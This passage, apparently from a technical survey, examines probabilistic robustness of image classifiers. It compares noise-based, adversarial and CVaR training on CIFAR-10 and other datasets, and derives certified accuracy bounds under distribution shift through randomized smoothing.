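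Another option is to keep the threshold but require less of the learner. If the learner only has to match, at tolerance $\rho$, the best quantile accuracy that the class achieves at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*$, a sample of order $\mathrm{VC}/((\rho-\rho^*)^2\gamma^2)$ suffices, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$ is 400 for $\rho=0.1$ and $\rho^*=0.05$, and 40,000 for $\rho=0.01$ and $\rho^*=0.005$. These are upper bounds with unstated constants, so fewer samples may suffice, but they suggest that learning at small tolerances takes a lot of data.

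Raman and colleagues also prove a result that favours worst-case training. A learner that minimises the worst-case error on a sample of order $\mathrm{VC}/(\rho^2\gamma^2)$ achieves a quantile accuracy of at least the best adversarial accuracy in the class minus $\gamma$. This holds for any noise distribution on the perturbation set, even one unknown during training. However, the theorem assumes an exact minimum, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates.

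### What a small tolerance saves in high dimensions

The other cost is accuracy. Robey and colleagues analyse it for two Gaussian classes with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so an input passes if it lies on the correct side and the part of its ball beyond the boundary has at most a fraction $\rho$ of the volume. For $0<\rho\le 1/2$ this requires a distance from the boundary of about

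$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

with the same $\Phi^{-1}$ as in the radius for randomized smoothing. At $\rho=0$ the distance is the full radius $\epsilon$.

The formula contains $\sqrt d$ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. Nearly all perturbations in the ball have a length close to $\epsilon$, but their component towards the boundary is only about $\epsilon/\sqrt d$.

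The difference between the best clean accuracy and the best quantile accuracy of a linear classifier therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but doesn't shrink at $\rho=0$. Robey and colleagues find the same jump at $\rho=0$ in linear regression. The table gives an example with $d=3{,}072$, $\epsilon=1$, classes of equal size and centres at a distance of 2 from the boundary.

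| Share of perturbations that must get the right label | Distance needed from the boundary | Inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97.7% |
| 99% | 0.042 | 97.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.067 | 97.3% |
| 99.9999% | 0.086 | 97.2% |
| All | 1 | 84.1% |

When the classes are equal in size, the same boundary is optimal in every row, and its clean accuracy is 97.7%. The difference of 13.6 percentage points between the first row and the last comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie too close to the boundary to count as robust. The robustness requirement moves the boundary and lowers clean accuracy only when one class is more common.

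The radius of 1 is realistic, since uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 1.00. On larger images, the length of the same noise per pixel also grows as $\sqrt d$, so the required distance stays at about 0.042. The effect of requiring robustness therefore vanishes in high dimensions only if the total length of the perturbation stays fixed, or if the classes move further apart as pixels are added.

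### Whether the requirement is too weak

The table can be read as an argument against probabilistic robustness. Surviving 99% of perturbations of length 1 takes almost no sacrifice because the requirement is so weak. The boundary may be only 0.042 away, and a change of length 0.042 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a fifth of one brightness step. Even if only one perturbation in a million may cause a failure, the boundary can be as close as 0.086. To push a flat boundary out to 0.5, the failure probability would have to be below $10^{-190}$, which is too small for any sampling method to distinguish from zero.

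By the same arithmetic, the two kinds of failure are related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues from theory and experiments that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". This is literally true for a flat boundary, because the distance to the boundary determines both. If a network with such a boundary fails on 1% of random perturbations of length 1, it must have an adversarial example at distance 0.042, and no strange defect in the network is needed to explain it. Ford and colleagues conclude that work on one problem should help with the other, and recommend also testing adversarial defences on corrupted images.

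For boundaries of other shapes, the failure rate alone does not determine the distance to the nearest error. A thin spike of errors may reach almost to the original input and have practically no volume. At the other extreme, the errors may all lie in the outermost shell of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the outer 1% of the volume begins at 0.999997 of the radius, so an input could fail on 1% of perturbations and still be safe from every attack shorter than that. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per value, and if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.042, whatever the shape of the original boundary.

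The objection therefore holds for attackers, but it has much less force when perturbations are random, because the distance to the boundary then matters only to the extent that it causes failures. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network meets the 99% requirement. A CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 94% of clean images correctly but met the requirement on only 79%.

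### Accuracy ceilings from ambiguous inputs

Some errors are unavoidable however much data there is. If 90% of careful annotators call a certain blurred picture a cat and 10% call it a dog, no classifier can match the label on more than 90% of such pictures on average. The lowest possible error rate on a population is called its Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study how much a robustness requirement adds to this minimum.

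Requiring robustness can lower the best achievable accuracy even if every label is certain. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the correct label changes at 0, and perturbations are uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1. The best clean accuracy is 100%. The best adversarial accuracy is 90%, because no classifier can be both correct and robust for all inputs within 0.1 of 0. At $\rho=0.1$, the best quantile accuracy is 92%.

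The 92% comes from an argument about overlap. Two nearby inputs with different labels share some of their perturbations. If both are to pass, each may lose at most a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations to the other label, so the shared part can be at most $2\rho$. This forces the two inputs apart. When each of $n$ input values can change by up to $\epsilon$, Zhang and Sun calculate that an input that passes must be at least

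$$\epsilon\,\big(1-(2\rho)^{1/n}\big)$$

from any input with a different prediction, with the distance measured by the largest change to a single value. In the example, $n=1$ and the distance is 0.08 on each side, which excludes 8% of inputs. Quantile accuracy can therefore be no higher than the best adversarial accuracy for this smaller perturbation set. Zhang and Sun also prove that the ceiling rises with the tolerance and always lies between the ceilings for adversarial and clean accuracy.

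For a CIFAR-10 image and $\rho=0.1$, the smaller set is only 0.05% as wide as the original one. This holds for an optimal classifier, but a real network can pass the quantile test and still have an adversarial example even closer than that.

The tiny distance also makes the ceiling optimistic. The distance assumes that the two inputs differ by the same amount in every value, the case in which the overlap shrinks fastest. If two classes differ in a single pixel, inputs have to stay $0.8\,\epsilon$ away from the boundary in that pixel, however many other pixels there are. Even when the ceiling is close to clean accuracy, there may be no classifier that reaches it.

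Zhang and Sun estimated the accuracy ceilings for four datasets at $\rho=0.1$. On the image datasets, the ceiling for quantile accuracy was close to that for clean accuracy and more than 27 percentage points above that for adversarial accuracy. On Chan, a small dataset whose classes alternate over short distances, the quantile ceiling was close to the adversarial ceiling and more than 20 points below the clean one. The advantage of the probabilistic requirement therefore depends on the data, as the extra sample size did in the models of Schmidt and colleagues.

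They also prove that an optimal classifier gives each input the most common label among the predictions for its perturbations. The proof changes the label of one input while keeping its neighbours' labels fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that relabelling all inputs by majority vote will help. But voting raised quantile accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and training method they tried, by 1.6 points on average.

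The estimated ceilings are uncertain, and the one for CIFAR-10 is probably too low. With noise of up to 2/255, a network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10, within 0.2 points of the estimated ceiling. Yet Robey and colleagues report 91.45%, which is above that ceiling, at the same tolerance under noise four times as large. Zhang and Sun use a slightly different measure that also requires a correct label for the unperturbed image, but that is unlikely to explain a higher score on a harder test. Calculating the ceiling requires the true probability of each label for each image. These probabilities have to be estimated, and the estimates for CIFAR-10 probably make the images look more ambiguous than they are.

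## Experiments that train networks in different ways and compare them

A developer who wants high accuracy under random noise can train the network on noisy images. Adversarial training is another option, because a network that withstands the most harmful perturbations should also withstand random ones. Experiments have given conflicting results about which works better. Robey and colleagues found that training on random perturbations gives higher accuracy under noise, as did Wang, Webb and Rainforth, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in PRBench. The results differ mostly because the studies use different strengths of test noise and treat images that a network misclassifies even without noise differently.

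### Random and worst-case perturbations in training

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The training program computes this loss on a batch of images, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. Corruption training first adds a random perturbation to each image, and draws a new one each time the image is used. A single draw is enough because the resulting adjustment is correct on average, so corruption training takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

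Adversarial training replaces the random perturbation with one that raises the loss as far as possible. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It improves a perturbation $\delta$ by repeating the step

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta+a\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\phi(f(x+\delta),y))\big),$$

where $a$ is the step size and $\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon$ limits the change in every pixel value to $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a common choice is ten steps of 2/255 with $\epsilon=8/255$. Every step takes a full pass forwards and backwards through the network, and the weights change only after the last one.

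Wang, Webb and Rainforth trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in four ways: on clean images, on images with uniform noise of two strengths, and on images perturbed by a seven-step PGD search. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs. Noise and attack sizes are the most that each pixel value can change, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1, so 0.03 stands for 8/255.

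| Test | Trained on clean images | Trained on noise up to 0.03 | Trained on noise up to 0.1 | Trained on PGD up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Noise up to 0.03 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 57.6 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| PGD attack up to 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 40.1 |

Corruption training at the weaker noise strength did best under that noise but gave almost no protection against attacks. Adversarial training took about six times as long.

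Under stronger noise, adversarial training did better only if the developer had not expected that noise. The adversarially trained network was ten points more accurate than the network trained on weak noise, but less accurate than the one trained on strong noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth recommend training on noise with a higher variance than the noise expected in use. However, the network trained on strong noise was about four points less accurate on clean images than the one trained on weak noise.

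Another experiment tested corruption training with unequal losses, weighting errors on the digit 8 in MNIST 100 times as heavily as other errors. The ordinarily trained network soon overfitted, and its loss on noisy images was orders of magnitude higher than that of the corruption-trained network. The corruption-trained network ended with a lower loss on noisy test images than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

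### Training on the worst few perturbations

Corruption training gives every perturbation equal weight, but quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.01$ depends on the worst 1% of perturbations around each image. Robey and colleagues designed a training method for this measure. Ideally, it would minimise the loss level that only a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations exceed. This level is hard to optimise, so they minimise an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations.

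Suppose an image has 20 perturbations, of which 18 give a loss of 0.1, one gives 2 and one gives 4. The average loss is 0.39 and the maximum is 4. With $\rho=0.1$, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, which is 3.

An equivalent formula avoids having to sort the losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_t\ \Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\phi-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $t$ separates the worst fraction $\rho$ of losses from the rest. In the example, any $t$ between 0.1 and 2 gives the minimum of 3. The training algorithm alternates between finding $t$ and adjusting the network:

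1. For each image in the batch, draw $M$ random perturbations and compute the loss on each.
2. Count the losses that are at least $t$. If there are $k$ of them, change $t$ by $-\eta\,(1-k/(\rho M))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. This raises $t$ when more than a fraction $\rho$ of the losses reach it, and lowers it when fewer do.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the losses above $t$, ignoring all the others.
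5. Move on to the next batch.

Robey and colleagues used 20 draws and $\eta=1$, and found no significant improvement from more than ten repetitions. On CIFAR-10, their CVaR-trained network reached a quantile accuracy of 88.55% at $\rho=0.01$, compared with 82.32% for PGD training and 79.17% for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 93.82%, about nine points above the PGD network's, but its accuracy under attack was 0.71%. The advantage in quantile accuracy was smaller on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where CVaR training reached 91.74% and the best alternative, training on random noise, reached 89.92%. On MNIST, CVaR training led PGD by only 0.2 points.

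These results don't establish that the improvement comes from concentrating on the worst perturbations. The value of $\rho$ used in training can differ from the one used in the test, and Robey and colleagues chose it from a list ranging from 0.01 to 4. To their surprise, larger values tended to give higher quantile accuracy. They suggest that training may be unstable when $\rho$ is small, and step 2 shows how this could happen. With $\rho=0.01$ and 20 draws, a single loss above $t$ raises $t$ by 4. That may put $t$ above every loss, in which case the image has no effect on the weights.

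When $\rho$ is above 1, it no longer represents a fraction of perturbations, and the threshold $t$ falls at every step because $k/(\rho M)$ is always less than 1. Once $t$ is below all the losses, every draw counts equally, and the method becomes corruption training with 20 draws per image. The paper doesn't report which $\rho$ produced the published figures.

Ordinary corruption training also had puzzlingly little effect in Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Training on one random perturbation per image gave a quantile accuracy of 79.19%, practically the same as training without noise, and accuracy under noise fell slightly, from 91.31% to 91.15%. Wang, Webb and Rainforth had found a three-point gain from the same kind of training, so Robey and colleagues' baseline may have been unusually weak.

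### PRBench and the images it leaves out

Zhang and colleagues used one protocol to compare ordinary training, corruption training with three kinds of noise, CVaR training, six forms of adversarial training and a hybrid called AT-PR. Their 229 models cover seven datasets and ten architectures, including vision transformers.

Most of the adversarial methods modify PGD training. TRADES, for example, adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues introduced another variant, KL-PGD. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, then trains on it with the usual cross-entropy loss.

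AT-PR uses adversarial search to reduce the share of perturbations that cause errors. It runs PGD from several starting points to find several misclassified versions of an image, then measures how far each lies from the nearest decision boundary. It trains on the version farthest from a boundary, because that version lies in the largest region where every perturbation causes an error.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually gives higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for these separate methods. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, PGD training (a form of adversarial training) scored 99.63% under uniform noise of up to 0.03, and corruption training scored 99.12%. With noise of up to 0.12, PGD training scored 94.85% and corruption training scored 70.48%.

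These scores leave out every image that the network misclassifies without noise, because Zhang and colleagues don't count a consistently wrong answer as robustness. In support, they cite an earlier paper's statement that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. However, counting those images as zero would give a lower average than leaving them out. PRBench's adversarial accuracy includes all test images, so its two types of robustness score have different denominators.

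Leaving out misclassified images hides the main drawback of adversarial training, which is lower clean accuracy. In an extreme case on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, an adversarially trained network scored 99.28% under noise of up to 0.03, and a corruption-trained network with the same architecture scored 97.31%. But the adversarially trained network classified only 42% of clean images correctly, compared with 79% for the corruption-trained one, so the corruption-trained network would give correct answers under noise far more often.

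### The same results with every image counted

Multiplying a PRBench score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. The table shows this share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform test noise. All figures except the training times are percentages.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
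|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 92.8 | 79.6 | – | – |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 46.3 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 87.2 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 160 |

At a test noise level of 0.03, training on uniform noise beats PGD by about 93% to 84%, which agrees with Wang, Webb and Rainforth. At 0.12, PGD leads by about 80% to 66%. The networks in the table were trained with perturbations of up to 0.03, so the second test uses noise four times as strong as the maximum used in training. Wang, Webb and Rainforth's table shows the same reversal for a network trained on noise that was too weak, and corruption training led again when the training noise was stronger.

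When the training noise is Gaussian, PGD no longer leads at a limit of 0.12, where the two methods tie at about 80%. At 0.08, Gaussian-noise training leads by about 90% to 82%. The likely reason is that Gaussian noise is harsher than uniform noise at the same nominal limit. For instance, the ordinary network keeps 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 0.12, but only 31% under Gaussian noise.

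The products slightly underestimate noise accuracy because they omit images that a network gets wrong when clean but right under noise. This can't explain PGD's lead over uniform-noise training at 0.12, because the uniform-noise network misclassifies only 5.8% of clean images, so its noise accuracy there is at most 72.2%. The same kind of bound doesn't settle the comparison at 0.03, because the PGD network misclassifies 16% of clean images. But Robey and colleagues counted every image and found that their PGD network had an accuracy of 84.15% under noise and 84.38% on clean images, which means few images can have changed from wrong to right.

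The omission may be larger under strong noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth's network trained on noise of up to 0.1 was two percentage points more accurate under that noise than on clean images, so the product would have omitted at least two points. The results for Gaussian-noise and PGD training are therefore too close to show which is better.

The advantage of adversarial training under strong noise also depends on the dataset. The next table gives the same products for ResNet-18 on six of the PRBench datasets. CINIC-10 mixes CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet images, and ImageNet-50 contains 50 ImageNet classes at full size. The table omits MNIST because its tests used much stronger noise.

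| Dataset | Uniform-noise training, test noise 0.03 | PGD training, test noise 0.03 | Uniform-noise training, test noise 0.12 | PGD training, test noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 83.7% | 67.9% | 18.0% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 57.6% | 30.4% | 51.7% |
| SVHN | 95.8% | 89.9% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.0% | 49.8% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
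| ImageNet-50 | 78.7% | 63.3% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

Under weak noise, corruption training leads on all six datasets, by 6 to 16 points. Under strong noise, it trails by a wide margin on three and leads on the other three, though only slightly on TinyImageNet. Independent pixel noise probably does less damage to larger images, because a network can average it out over more pixels. On CINIC-10, Gaussian-noise training raises the result from 18.0% to 44.0%, still well below PGD, so the tie on CIFAR-10 doesn't generalize.

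The results also depend on architecture. PRBench includes five vision transformers that were pretrained on other images before training on CIFAR-10. With noise of up to 0.12, uniform-noise training beat PGD on four of them by about two to four points, and the fifth was close to a tie. These leads are small enough that the omitted images could change them. Still, the results don't support the idea that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness without a tradeoff, since the PGD transformers were also 10 to 18 points less accurate on clean images.

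### Quantile accuracy and the two versions of CVaR

For quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.01$ and noise of up to 0.03, the same calculation gives 89.4% for uniform-noise training, 85.2% for ordinary training, 83.2% for CVaR and 82.2% for PGD. Only the PGD figure agrees with Robey and colleagues' results, in which the CVaR network reached 88.55% and the noise-trained network 79.19%. In PRBench, then, uniform-noise training, which takes the least compute, does best on the measure that CVaR training was meant to improve.

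One possible explanation is that the two studies trained with different values of $\rho$. Robey and colleagues found that a smaller $\rho$ lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under a PGD attack. The CVaR network in PRBench has lower clean accuracy than theirs and much higher accuracy under PGD, which would be expected if Zhang and colleagues used a smaller $\rho$. Their using a smaller $\rho$ would also fit the observation that larger values work better.

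The PRBench results also cast doubt on the apparent gain under attack. The CVaR network classified 41.79% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack and 33.45% under a twenty-step one, but 0.0% under two stronger attacks, so the ten-step attack had missed many errors. Robey and colleagues present rising accuracy under PGD as evidence that their method approaches worst-case robustness when $\rho$ is small, but much of that rise might disappear under stronger attacks.

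Both studies test each image with 100 random perturbations and pass it if at most one causes an error. This is a small sample for a 1% tolerance, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% still passes about 40% of the time. The comparison between methods is still useful because the same rule applies to all of them, but the absolute figures are rough and aren't statistical guarantees for individual images.

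### Noise of a different kind

Training on one kind of noise can help with another. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found evidence of this when they trained an MNIST network on Cauchy noise, which is usually moderate but sometimes extremely large, and tested it under uniform noise.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise and tested each on all three. With weak noise on CIFAR-10, the choice of training noise hardly mattered. Every noise-trained network kept more than 98.6% of its correct answers under each type of test noise. The differences were large under Gaussian noise of up to 0.12, where the uniform-noise network classified 46% of all images correctly, the Gaussian-noise network 66% and the PGD-trained network 77%. Under uniform noise, Gaussian-noise training had matched PGD training.

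On MNIST, however, adversarial training was less reliable under the strongest noise. All the networks were trained with perturbations of up to 0.3. In a test with Laplace noise of up to 0.45, PGD training scored 87.7% and Laplace-noise training scored 99.5%. Clean accuracy was above 99% for both, so leaving out misclassified images makes almost no difference to these scores.

All these tests use noise that changes pixels at random, so they don't show how the methods compare under blur, fog or a change of camera.

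### The time each method takes

Robey and colleagues describe CVaR training as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but on ResNet-18 Zhang and colleagues measured 61 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for CVaR training and 30 for PGD. CVaR training was slower in these settings because it used 20 draws, which means running the network 20 times per image in each repetition of step 1, while PGD takes ten steps in total. Fewer draws could make it faster, but Robey and colleagues found that more draws made the networks more robust.

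At these speeds, 100 passes take about 5 minutes with corruption training, 50 minutes with PGD, 1 hour 42 minutes with CVaR and almost four and a half hours with AT-PR. For the largest transformer, with 307 million parameters, one pass took 82 seconds with corruption training and 950 seconds with PGD.

AT-PR's long training time seems hard to justify. On this ResNet, KL-PGD did slightly better on clean images, under both noise levels and under AutoAttack, and it trained in a sixth of the time. It also had higher accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with the two other CIFAR-10 architectures for which Zhang and colleagues tested both methods.

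### Differences between training and test images

In Wang, Webb and Rainforth's experiment, the adversarially trained network was 67.3% accurate under attack on its training images but 40.1% accurate on test images, a generalization gap of 27.2 points. The noise-trained network's gap under noise was 5.7 points, about the same as the ordinary network's gap on clean images. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that ResNet-18 had a gap of 25.0 points under attack after PGD training and 4.8 points under noise after uniform-noise training.

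Both the training method and the test contribute to the contrast. Under the same weak noise in PRBench, PGD training had a gap of 11.4 points between training and test scores, more than twice that of uniform-noise training. Zhang and colleagues evidently included all images in these gaps. If they had excluded misclassified ones, the PGD network's test score of 99.63% and gap of 11.4 points would imply a training score of 111%.

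A small gap isn't always a sign of success. Noise-trained networks also have a gap of almost zero under attack, because they fail on nearly all images in both sets.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gaps with a stability analysis, which measures how much a trained network would change if one training image were different. If a training method is stable, the network it produces doesn't depend heavily on any single image, so the network's performance on training images is a good guide to its performance on new ones. Stability depends on how smoothly the training loss varies with the weights. A slight change in the weights can change which perturbation is most harmful, and the gradient of the worst-case loss then jumps. The gradient of the average loss over random perturbations doesn't jump in this way if the loss for each perturbation is smooth.

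To express this, suppose that the gradients at two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by at most $a\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+b$. The constant $b$ allows for jumps. With $N$ training images, $S$ training steps of decreasing size, and a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights, the gap is at most

$$\frac1N+\frac{2L^2+N\,L\,b}{a\,(N-1)}\,S.$$

For a fixed number of steps, as $N$ grows, the bound shrinks towards zero if $b=0$ but approaches $LbS/a$ if $b$ is positive, so more data can't remove that term. Zhang and colleagues prove the bound for adversarial training with a positive $b$, and argue that $b=0$ for corruption and CVaR training. They also show that penalising differences between clean and perturbed outputs, as TRADES does, can reduce $b$. In their experiments, TRADES had a gap of 16.1 points under attack, nine points smaller than PGD's.

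The analysis gives a plausible reason for the larger gaps, but it doesn't predict their size. For adversarial training, $b$ is the sum of a term proportional to the perturbation size $\epsilon$ and a term that doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training and its loss has no jumps, yet the formula still gives a positive $b$. The claim about CVaR is also doubtful for small $\rho$, because CVaR approaches the worst-case loss as $\rho$ approaches zero, so the sudden changes in gradient should return.

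Filtering the training data can also reduce the gap without giving up adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues combined a filtering method with TRADES, the gap under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.5 to 10.4 points and each pass took 16 seconds instead of 25. Clean accuracy rose from 83.3% to 83.6%, still about ten points below that of corruption training.

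## Proved accuracy bounds for shifted populations

A classifier that is 95% accurate on the old population can be 0% accurate on a new one, because the new population may consist entirely of inputs like the 5% it gets wrong. Testing on old data can't rule this out, so any guarantee for new populations has to assume some limit on the shift.

Unlabelled inputs from the new population help only partly. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers procedures that use labelled data from the old population and unlabelled inputs from the new one to either certify a maximum error rate or decline to. Suppose the maximum is 5%, and more than 5% of new inputs lie in a region where the old population has none. The classifier could be wrong on every input in that region, and the data would look the same. A procedure that seldom issues false certificates must therefore decline nearly every time. If the classifier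 may abstain on a fifth of inputs, the share of unfamiliar inputs above which this happens rises from 5% to 24%.

### Three ways to measure a shift

Researchers usually choose a distance between populations and define the ambiguity set as all populations within some radius $\varepsilon$ of the old one. The aim here is a lower bound on accuracy, although some methods use an ambiguity set to calibrate prediction sets.

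A classifier's accuracy can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the original and shifted populations. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two populations, and a correct prediction is one such event. In the pneumonia example, where the disease rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, the distance is 0.049, so a classifier that was 95% accurate remains at least 90.1% accurate.

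An $f$-divergence compares the two densities point by point, by averaging a convex function of their ratio $q/p$ over the old population. One member of this family is the square of the Hellinger distance $H$:

$$H^2=1-\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz.$$

$H$ is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no overlap. For the pneumonia example it is 0.137.

Both distances fail when every input changes slightly. If a new camera makes every image a little brighter, and none of the brighter images occurs in the old population, the total variation and Hellinger distances both reach their maximum of 1. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far inputs move. A coupling pairs examples from the old population with examples from the new one, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest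 average distance between paired examples that any coupling achieves. It is at most 0.1 if every image moves by 0.1, or if a tenth of the images move by 1 and the rest stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two examples with different labels to infinity, so inputs can move but must keep their labels. Any change in label frequencies therefore makes the Wasserstein distance infinite. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits classifiers for fairness, proves that every population in its Wasserstein ambiguity set has the same frequencies of labels and demographic groups as the original.

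| Shift | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein, labels fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients | 0.049 | 0.137 | infinite |
| Every image moves by 0.1, to an image absent from the old population | 1 | 1 | at most 0.1 |
| The correct label changes from "cat" to "dog" for 2% of inputs | 0.02 | 0.141 | infinite |

A shift within a small total variation or Hellinger radius can change a small part of the population drastically, while a shift within a small Wasserstein radius can change the whole population slightly.

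### Using noise to limit the loss of accuracy

Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any network, provided the classifier adds random noise to each input before labelling it. Let $S(x)$ be the distribution of noisy versions of $x$, and let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that a sample from $S(x)$ gets the label $y$. The average of $\bar h$ over a population is the noise accuracy defined in the first section. The proof has three steps.

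1. Compare two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same label $y$. Their chances of a correct label can't differ by more than the total variation distance between $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$. Choose an increasing, concave function $\psi$ for which this distance is at most $\psi(d)$ when the inputs are a distance $d$ apart. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\psi(d)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

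because the plane that best separates the two clouds of noise lies halfway between their centres.

2. Take a coupling of the two populations with an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Paired examples have the same label, since otherwise the average would be infinite. The difference in accuracy between the populations is the average difference within pairs, so it is at most the average of $\psi(d)$.

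3. Because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

$$\text{new accuracy}\ \ge\ \text{old accuracy}-\psi(\varepsilon).$$

Suppose the noisy classifier is 85% accurate on the old population, with $\sigma=0.5$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\psi(\varepsilon)=2\Phi(0.1)-1=0.080$, so its accuracy is at least 77.0% on every population in the ambiguity set. If a tenth of the images move by 1 and the rest stay the same, the second step bounds the loss in accuracy at 6.8 points. The third step raises this bound to 8.0 points, the same as for a shift that moves every image by 0.1.

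The table gives the guaranteed limit on the loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

| Average distance $\varepsilon$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 38.3 |

More noise reduces the loss but, as in pointwise smoothing, it also lowers the accuracy that the classifier starts from.

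If $d$ is the $\ell_2$ distance between images, these shifts are tiny. A distance of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. Brightening every value by ten steps gives a distance of 2.17, and at $\sigma=0.5$ the bound on the accuracy loss is then 97 percentage points.

### Shifts in colour, hue and brightness

For changes such as lighting, Kumar and colleagues measure distance by the strength of the transformation instead of the change in pixel values. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector $\theta = (\theta_R, \theta_G, \theta_B)$ that turns one into the other, or infinity if no such vector exists.

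The classifier now adds noise to $\theta$ instead of the pixels. The proof requires two transformations in a row to equal a single one with the two parameters added. Randomly transforming a shifted image is then the same as transforming the original with noise centred on the shift, so the first step of the proof holds with the same $\psi$.

Kumar and colleagues tested four versions on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network:

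- **Colour, Gaussian noise.** With $\sigma=10$, an average shift of 1 costs at most 4.0 points. Doubling the red in every image is a shift of at most 1. Noise this strong usually leaves one colour channel far brighter than the other two.
- **Colour, random channel.** The classifier keeps one channel at random, rescales it and sets the others to zero. A colour shift doesn't affect the result, so $\psi$ is zero and the guaranteed accuracy is 87.1% for a colour shift of any size.
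- **Hue.** The classifier rotates all hues by a random angle from the full circle. An image and its hue-shifted version then produce the same distribution of noisy images, and the guaranteed accuracy is 87.9% for any hue shift.
- **Brightness and saturation.** The noise is uniform between 0 and $a$ for both parameters, and the loss is at most $\varepsilon/a$. With $a=12$, a shift of 1 costs at most 8.3 points. The proof assumes that neither parameter is negative, so it covers increases but not decreases.

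For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an ordinarily trained network's measured accuracy on randomly shifted images. This is a strong result because the guarantee holds even for the worst shift in the ambiguity set.

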